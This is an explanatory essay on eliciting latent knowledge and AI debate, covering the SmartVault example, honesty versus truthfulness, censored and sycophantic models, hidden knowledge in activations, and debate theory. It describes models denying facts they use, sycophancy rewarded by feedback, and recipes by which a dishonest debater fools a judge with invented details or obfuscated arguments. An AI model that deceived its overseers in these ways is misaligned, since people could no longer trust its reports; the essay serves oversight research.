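# Can debate between AI systems surface knowledge a model holds but will not state?

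## What it is for a model to know something and not say it

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gave the problem its name, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented it as an open problem. Early in 2022, ARC awarded $274,000 in prizes after a call for solutions drew 197 proposals.

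The problem arises in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model first learns to predict human writing. People often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text may not be the truest one, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. Developers then adjust the model using feedback on its answers, and the quality of that feedback is limited by the judgement of whoever gives it.

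Debate is one proposed way to get a model to state what it knows but does not say. Two copies of the model argue for opposing answers before a person or a weaker model, which judges the debate, and each copy is rewarded for winning. The reward is meant to lead a copy to reveal a fact when doing so would help it win. Whether this works depends on why the model did not state the fact and, more basically, on what it means for a model to know something.

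### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues base their account on the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. The AI searches through many action sequences, people (or a model that imitates their ratings) judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

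Some sequences produce footage that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor has to account for the screen to predict that footage correctly, so the tampering is represented somewhere in its internal calculations, even though it outputs only video that doesn't reveal the tampering. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a model represents about the world that the person questioning it cannot observe or check directly.

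One possible fix is to add a second output to the predictor, a reporter, which uses the same internal calculations to answer questions in words. People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and hope that it still answers well in harder ones. But two quite different reporters would get a perfect score in that training.

A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that hold the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person watching would conclude, and reports that. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. When a well-made fake would fool the person, the translator reports that the diamond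 is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training data make learnable mistakes, the simulator even fits the labels better than the translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows" and leave the decision to human judgement, but they list signs that together make a strong case: the question concerns something definite in the world, the model understands the relevant words well enough to predict how people use them, and some feature of its computation varies reliably with the fact and helps explain why the model performs well. A predictor that forecasts the visible consequences of a diamond's theft, while its reporter denies the theft, shows all of these signs. The questioner need not understand how the theft worked. In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra wrote that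 even if a robber used technology beyond human comprehension, the diamond's absence would still be a plain fact. Charlie Steiner objected that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so the diamond alone does not settle the answer. His objection is strongest in strange borderline cases, which the report deliberately sets aside.

### Honest answers and truthful answers

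*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It first defines "latent" as unknown to the questioner. A fact can be latent for people because the model observes something they do not, just as Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846 when other astronomers could only infer its position. A fact can also be latent because the model interprets the same data better than people do. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser-ranging feed, but only the drone can turn it into shapes and distances.

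Debate experiments come in the same two forms. In one, information asymmetry, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. In the other, a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. Neither form requires a model to withhold what it knows. For example, a drone that gives the distance whenever the operator asks has latent knowledge, even though it states that knowledge.

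In the definitions of Friedl and colleagues, an answer is truthful if it is in fact true, and honest if it reports what the model itself takes to be most probable. Write $Y$ for the thing the question is about, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ for everything the model observes when it answers, and $M^A$ for the model's own picture of how the world works. The answer $y$ is honest exactly when, for every possible value $\hat{y}$,

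$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D).$$

A model that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it doesn't mention the probabilities.

An answer can be honest without being truthful. Suppose a football referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, the referee discounts the report and rules it offside. The ruling is false, but it is honest because it matches what the referee believes. Now suppose the referee believes a goal was onside but disallows it to please the crowd. If the player was in fact offside, the referee has given a truthful answer dishonestly.

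In experiments, a score against an answer key measures truthfulness. It is evidence about honesty only if there is separate evidence of what the model thought was probable. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, truthfulness and honesty coincide for a capable enough model with enough information, because its best guesses are then correct. They also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model.

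The idea that a model can know something and not say it presupposes that the model has beliefs, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it does. Some theories tie belief to internal representations that meet certain standards, while others tie it to patterns of behaviour. Sceptics regard talk of model beliefs as anthropomorphism. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that belief is a less demanding notion than conscious experience, so people can ascribe beliefs to a language model, much as they do to animals, without supposing that those beliefs are just like a person's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a purely conversational model takes no actions apart from its utterances, so when it asserts one thing and later the opposite, it is not obvious what evidence would show which one it believes.

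*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether models act as though they hold beliefs. If a model does, a single number per case, inferred from some of its responses, ought to predict the others. The study used 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked models for 16 outputs on every case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, but it did much less well for weaker models. This is decent support for "belief" as a working tool, but it doesn't show whether a model knows something it does not say. A human simulator could pass the same test, because its outputs would also follow a single number, the evaluator's degree of belief.

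### Four reasons for silence

A model can fail to state what it knows for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The plainest case is suppression, in which training or some incentive leads the model to deny or omit a fact that it can otherwise use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose training includes political censorship. These models often refuse, deflect or make false claims when asked about the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked how policy in Xinjiang has affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually gave false answers, such as that the government had always protected them, but it occasionally answered truthfully, which is the evidence that it has the knowledge.

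Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted the knowledge themselves. In one version they trained a model on 500 personal questions with answers that always suited a woman, and added examples in which the model denied knowing the user's gender. The trained model did far better than chance on new two-choice questions that only the user's gender could decide, but when a user asked it outright, it replied that it had no information about gender. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use a fact it denies knowing. The setup is artificial, though, and a secret planted in one short round of training may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary development.

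A model may also answer with what the evaluator would believe, as the human simulator does. It then withholds what it knows wherever the evaluator is wrong, whatever the subject. A common form of this is sycophancy, in which a chatbot defers to its user's views. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I believe 18-12 = 5", and counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families, which agreed with a user's false belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it as an opinion.

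Feedback can reward this behaviour. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a small model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and had it judge whether the answer was correct. Their reward imitated a suggestible evaluator. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point and approving it earned $s$ points, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so false approval earned more whenever $s$ was above 1. The trained model's false approval rate was 47.9%. In another version, the training prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the final test described one who was not suggestible at all. The rate fell to 21.6%, which suggests that much of the error did not come from ignorance of arithmetic. Two details weaken the example. The rate was already 47.4% before this training, so the reward preserved the habit more than it created it, and in three of the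 nine runs, describing the evaluator did not break the habit.

A further difficulty is that a sycophantic model may not be withholding knowledge. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models also revise their answers towards claims from sources other than the user, more so when the claims look well supported, and that they defer to the user even when no approval is at stake. On this account, the model gives the user's word too much weight as evidence. Since the user's claim is part of $\mathrm{pa}^D$, it may change which value the model takes to be most probable. The model's answer would then be honest but false, and a debate would have no unstated knowledge to surface. However, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work that traced sycophancy to the late layers of a network, where deference to the user overrides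 facts the model has learned. That looks more like knowledge that is present but unstated. Both probably happen, and a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which.

Sometimes a model knows something but cannot justify it or put it into words. Christiano and colleagues imagine a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it to output the right shapes might well cost much less than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Such a system could give its answer but not a reason for anyone else to accept it. A model may also lack words for what it knows because its internal picture does not use human concepts. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that forecasts society from alien principles about memes. These principles never refer to the beliefs of individual people, so the AI has no ready-made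 answer to a question about what one person believes. Both examples are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues thought the language models of 2021 might already do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, but they did not measure this.

Finally, the signal inside a model can favour the right answer while its output does not, with no incentive to conceal anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three open models, small by current standards, on about 1,700 factual questions such as who someone's spouse is or which label an artist recorded for. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$, which gives each candidate answer a number. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks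 the right way round:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\,\right].$$

An external method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method may use activations, the numerical states a model computes while processing text. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these. They call it hidden knowledge when the internal method scores higher than every external one. The internal method scored higher in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, with a gap of 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

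The classifier learned from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. Still, these failures are hard to see as suppression, because no developer has a motive to hide who published a record, and neither repeated sampling nor asking the model to check its answer closed the gap.

### Other ways to reach unstated knowledge

Debate has three main alternatives. Direct elicitation changes the prompt, the sampling or the model's weights until the model states the fact itself. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the opening words of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let it continue. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations rather than its output to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work in which probes recovered correct answers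 from models whose outputs were wrong. Consistency methods search the activations, without using labels of true and false, for a signal that behaves as a belief should, such as one that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Contrast-consistent search, which EleutherAI has built on, is one such method.

Unlike other methods, debate has to pass everything through a judge, which makes its successes easy to misread. A debater that quotes a passage the judge has not read supplies information that a cooperative model might have supplied on request. The quotation reveals withheld knowledge only if the same model, questioned alone, would have denied the passage or left it out. Christiano and colleagues gave debate a supporting role, as one way to train assistants that help people understand more of what an AI is doing. They argued that a reporter could then learn to simulate those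 better-informed people, and would still fail to report whatever they could not understand.

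## How debate is meant to bring out what a model knows

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount, and training adjusts each agent to win as often as it can.

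Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't win by switching her answer to Hawaii, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

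Agents debating a holiday follow one branch of a huge tree of possible arguments rather than listing everything that matters. If each agent picks the strongest reply available, the end of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who can't rate an opening move can still count the score once two strong players have finished.

The agents are allowed to agree. Irving and colleagues hope that training leads to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on alone, in which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, a user can rely on the opening answer and skip the debate. Debate could therefore surface knowledge either during the argument, when an opponent reveals a fact, or in the opening answer, if a model has learned that opponents expose lies.

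A game that Irving and colleagues built for human players shows how the threat of exposure can make a claim credible even when nobody checks it. Both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If Bob doesn't reveal it, the judge has good reason to believe Alice.

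### Why the opponent is a copy of the same model

In the SmartVault example, the AI might report that the diamond is safe while a screen in front of the camera hides its theft. A person who doubts the report would not know where to look. A second copy of the AI has the same internal representation of the vault, including the screen, and if it is rewarded for beating the first copy in a debate, it benefits from mentioning the screen.

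Ordinary feedback rewards a model for matching what the evaluator already believes, so a model can do well by simulating the evaluator instead of reporting what it knows. Debate rewards a model for matching what the judge will believe after hearing the best case against the model's answer. This is a better target, but it is still the judge's belief, which may be false.

Another reason Irving and colleagues used copies is that copies are equally strong. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. They also suggested letting each agent read the other's activations from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Even then, Bob may be certain that Alice is lying and still have nothing to show the judge.

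The case for expecting disclosure rests on four premises:

1. The opponent knows the hidden fact and can put it into words.
2. Disclosing the fact raises the opponent's chance of winning.
3. The judge can check what the opponent discloses.
4. Lies are harder to sustain than to refute.

A second copy of the model has the same knowledge as the first, but it also shares every gap between what the model represents and what it can say. It would presumably do no better on the questions where Gekhman and colleagues found knowledge that never reached the model's output. Debate is a more natural remedy for suppressed knowledge and for answers shaped to please an evaluator, because in those cases the model can state what it knows but has no incentive to.

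The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose what the other hides. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for behaving honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to score against, so the agents could agree on a consistent pair of lies. Training with a zero-sum reward might still leave both debaters silent, but neither would gain from protecting the other.

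A judge can check a claim only against available evidence. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden for good. Nor can anyone usefully debate where a diamond is if no frame, sensor reading or log available to the judge bears on its location. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to something a human fully understood.

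Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is difficult in a debate, though they call this an empirical question. The intuition is that a lie has to fit the facts around it, and the liar can't choose which of those facts the opponent raises. In the photograph game, Alice says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie. But people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which gives an advantage to a lie that matches the judge's beliefs.

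### What debate can decide with perfect players

Irving and colleagues backed their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that labels a statement true or false. Alone, $H$ can settle only easy questions. If an agent may show it a solution, $H$ can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a large sudoku. If a second agent may attack that solution, $H$ can settle harder questions again, and each further round adds another layer. In a debate of $n$ statements about a question $Q$, where Alice argues for "yes", Alice can force a win exactly when

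$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(Q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1.$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her a good next one whatever Bob replies, and so on until $H$ returns "true". If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

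Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a large computation. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first $2^{20}$ numbers, roughly a million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number at a time. Alice also states the count for the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

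The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation and Bob names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a circuit of $s$ logic gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

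All of this assumes that the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs on the small statement at the end. For such debaters, honest and truthful answers are the same. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor, but it doesn't show whether a trained model would play this well.

Because real debaters have limited computing power, they can produce obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flawed step neither debater can locate. For such debaters, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if the answering model is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium.

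Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove something stronger for claims that don't hang on any single piece of support. Say that a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so Alice has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from Alice's two-thirds and has at least a

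$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

chance of landing on a misdescribed one. Repeating the debate raises the chance. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. Under these rules, honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The price is that Alice can't use a fragile argument even when it is correct.

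### Disclosure when nobody can fake a fact

Economists had studied a related problem for decades. A seller knows things about a product that a buyer does not, and can reveal or withhold this information but cannot falsify it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between such parties brings out all the information.

Disclosure doesn't always require competition. If a buyer knows that every car has a crash-test rating and that the seller wants a sale, the buyer can treat a missing rating as a bad one. Every seller except the one with the worst rating then does better by disclosing. But this only works if the buyer knows what could have been disclosed. A person questioning a model about latent knowledge usually doesn't know which fact is missing, and so learns little from the model's silence.

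Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is poorly informed or not very shrewd. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, it can be enough, and can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge. This is probably the best support economics offers for debate. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate the key condition, which is that whatever the facts are, some party wants them known. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium. When two debaters defend opposite answers, the one with the true answer wants the facts known.

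Rivalry alone does not guarantee disclosure. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to publish evidence on their own drug. Each drug works well for 20% of customers. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because most customers learn that the published drug would not work well for them. If both publish, each sells to 34%. Both would gain from publishing together, but each sells more by not publishing, whatever the other does, so neither publishes and customers learn nothing.

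If each company can instead publish evidence about its rival's drug, each will want to, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Debate between copies of a model resembles this case, because Bob can reveal what is wrong with Alice's answer even if Alice doesn't admit it.

Often both sides have something true to say. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists, one for raising the minimum wage and one against, to give four historical examples each. One economist has 32 suitable examples and the other has 8, so both can supply four, and the politician learns nothing from the fact that they do. The politician can still test who had more to choose from, for example by announcing a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and siding with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with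 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the weaker side wins about 0.2% of the time.

Heckett and Conitzer also prove that if each party knows what the other could say, the error can shrink much faster as the right side's advantage in arguments grows. Two copies of one model nearly meet that condition. The judge must still be able to verify each example, and the right side must have more of them.

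### When the judge runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, kept the assumption that lies fail and limited how much the judge will listen to. In their model the world is a long list of features, and each debater has $N$ turns, revealing one feature per turn. Their debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would test it. The judge's final estimate $\hat{f}$ is the average of the correct answer over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. If the debaters gave the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first debater's reward is

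$$u_1 = |\hat{f} - a_2| - |\hat{f} - a_1|,$$

and the second debater's reward is $-u_1$. A debater therefore does well when the judge's estimate ends up closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

If the correct answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate leads to that answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, the error can be as large as possible.

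A version of their example with locks illustrates the problem. The diamond is safe only if ten locks are all closed, the judge considers each lock equally likely to be open or closed, and each debater has five turns. All ten locks are in fact closed. The debater arguing "safe" reveals five closed locks, while the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant features. The judge then gives "safe" a probability of $(1/2)^5$, about 3%. Both debaters can foresee this, so the best opening answer for each is 3%, and the reward trains them to give it even though both know that every lock is closed.

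Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, since one side needs a longer argument than the other. They also describe other troublesome cases. If the question is whether the number of open locks is odd, the judge stays at 50% until the last lock is revealed. In another case, a dishonest debater keeps raising alarming but fixable problems, and the opponent has to use a turn to explain each one away. They suggest, as a practical warning sign, that if swapping the order of speaking changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

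### What happens when some inventions succeed

Real judges believe some invented details, so suppose the diamond is gone, Alice argues that it is gone, and Bob argues that it is safe. Alice can disclose a true detail, such as the edge of the screen in one video frame. Bob has no true detail that helps him, but he can invent one, such as a record of a recent inspection. After hearing any reply, the judge believes a true detail with probability $q$ and an invented one with probability $f$. If the judge believes exactly one debater's detail, that debater wins. Otherwise the judge tosses a coin.

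Let $a$ be the chance that the judge believes Alice's detail: $q$ if Alice discloses, $f$ if Alice invents one and 0 if Alice stays silent. Let $b$ be the chance for Bob, which is $f$ or 0. If the two chances are independent, Alice wins with probability

$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

With $q$ fixed at 0.8, Alice's chances of winning are:

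| Alice | Bob | $f = 0.2$ | $f = 0.7$ | $f = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| silent | invents | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| invents | silent | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| invents | invents | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| discloses | silent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| discloses | invents | 80% | 55% | 50% |

While $q$ is greater than $f$, Alice does best by disclosing the fact, whatever Bob does. Bob always gains by inventing, so the last row describes what skilled players would do. Alice's chance of winning there is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(q-f)$, which falls to $\frac{1}{2}$ as $f$ approaches $q$. When $f$ equals $q$, Alice still has a reason to speak, because silence would be worse, so the fact reaches the transcript, but the judge cannot tell it from a fabrication.

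*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that in the limiting case where debaters have opposed interests and can say anything without penalty, even a judge who uses the best possible decision rule makes as many errors as one who ignores the debate.

If the debaters can choose their answers, the same comparison determines which ones they choose. When both say "gone", each wins half the time. A debater who switches to "safe" wins with probability $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}(q-f)$, which is less than half if $q > f$ and more than half if $q < f$. So if the judge finds the false story easier to believe, both debaters have a reason to tell it.

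*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) proves a similar result for two debaters and two possible answers, with a judge who takes evidence at face value. Both debaters give the answer whose evidence is slightly more persuasive, whether or not it is true, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to choose the other. With three debaters, the number of debaters giving an answer outweighs the small difference in persuasiveness, so their slight preference for the judge to be right or wrong decides which answer all three give.

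An obvious remedy is to make a debater lose whenever the judge rejects its detail. Against a silent opponent, offering a detail then improves a debater's chance of winning only if the judge is more likely than not to believe it. This deters inventions when $f$, the chance that the judge believes an invention, is below one half. But it also deters true disclosures when $q$, the chance that the judge believes a true detail, is below one half, as it is for facts that the judge finds hard to check. It would be much better to lower $f$ without changing $q$.

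### Cross-examining a saved copy

Debaters commonly defend a false claim by changing its meaning when it is challenged. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that this happened repeatedly at OpenAI in late 2019, when people debated tricky physics questions before non-expert judges. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "its displacement" means that of the ice alone, it does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means that of the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater can defend whichever step the opponent attacks by choosing the meaning that makes that step true.

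The rules let an opponent restore a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim, before it knew which step would be attacked, and ask it whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says "ice only", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "ice and air", the opponent attacks the supposed increase. If the debater later contradicts the copy's answer, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

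A dispute about primes shows the same trap. The dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and defends this by claiming that there are five up to 10, when there are four. It then claims that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If that range excludes 5, the claim is false, because only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice, because 5 is also among the primes up to 5. A saved copy of the debater has to commit to one reading before it knows which error the opponent will attack.

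The method suits AI debaters better than people because a model's state is easy to save, and the opponent, itself a copy of the model, can predict the saved copy's answers and plan its attack. In theory, those answers work like a complete written record of the dishonest debater's position, even when that record would be far too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues report that, under perfect play, this extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are enormously long.

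A debater now has an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, although all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. A saved copy might also answer evasively, and they could only hope that a judge would penalise this.

Whether debate can expose knowledge that a model denies having depends largely on how consistent the denial is. The rules of Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. Some denials are inconsistent, as Qwen3's about Xinjiang was. If a model admits a fact in one answer out of ten, asking ten times independently produces at least one admission about 65% of the time, and the opponent can show that admission alongside the denial. If the model gives the same denial every time, the opponent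 has no contradiction to show and again needs evidence that the judge can check.

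## Knowledge that cannot be turned into a checkable argument

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano set the ambitious aim of using debate to let people learn anything a model knows. If a model can efficiently find the right answer to a question, the rules of the debate should favour that answer, using a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation.

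One hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or arithmetic. The other is generalising from data, as when a radiologist who has seen thousands of scans recognises a tumour. Knowledge gained from data is often tacit, which means its holder can use it reliably but cannot explain the reasons behind it.

Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that it would also reach much of what a model learns from data, because even an answer that came from intuition may have a long supporting argument that a person can follow step by step. That argument need not resemble the way the model found the answer, and the debaters would only need to unpack the part they disagreed about. This hope weakened when people debated physics problems, because dishonest debaters could often make arguments with a fatal error that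 nobody could find.

### Building an argument around a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such obfuscated arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can check and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together these imply $F$, which Bob knows is false. In formal logic, "if $A$ then $F$" is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. Bob therefore knows that Alice has made one false assertion, but he can only guess which.

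Alice can defend each assertion in the same way, using further statements that neither debater can check. Each round doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds 1,023 of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ assertions are true. Questioning a saved copy of Alice doesn't help Bob, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

Alice chooses a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if her answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process. She ends up either defending something true or relying on so many false assumptions that a false answer becomes easy to defend.

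Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number $n$ is prime, then $2^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Tests for much larger numbers use a similar principle.

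Assume that both debaters can run such a test on RSA-2048 but neither can factor it. Alice argues that it has no smaller prime factors. She picks a number $X$ and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below $X$ and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't reliably tell which. If he could reliably tell which ranges contain a factor, he could find one by halving the range about a thousand times.

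Bob can offer a proof that his test is reliable, also in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never wrongly calls a number composite. Alice can reply, as Bob did to her, that one of these steps must be wrong, though she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find an error in his proof counts in his favour. They had no such answer for the physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

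### What the judge sees

Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20 steps chosen at random. The chance of finding the flaw is

$$\frac{20}{1{,}000} = 2\%.$$

The other 98% of the time, all 20 steps are correct, as they would be in an honest argument. If the judge initially thinks a sound argument and a flawed one are equally likely, finding 20 correct steps should raise the probability that this one is sound only to $1/(1+0.98)$, or about 50.5%.

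The difficulty comes from long arguments that fail if any single step fails, not from length alone. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would find an error about 88% of the time.

The debaters' comments don't help the judge much. An honest Bob faced with a flawed argument says that there is an error somewhere but he can't find it, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can find an error will accept false conclusions, but distrusting long arguments will lead the judge to reject true conclusions.

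In the SmartVault, one copy of the AI might go through 1,000 sensor readings, each of which looks normal, and conclude that the diamond is safe. The other copy might recognise a theft from the overall pattern but be unable to say which reading is misleading. It can put its knowledge in the transcript by telling the judge that the diamond is gone, but it can't give the judge a reason to believe this.

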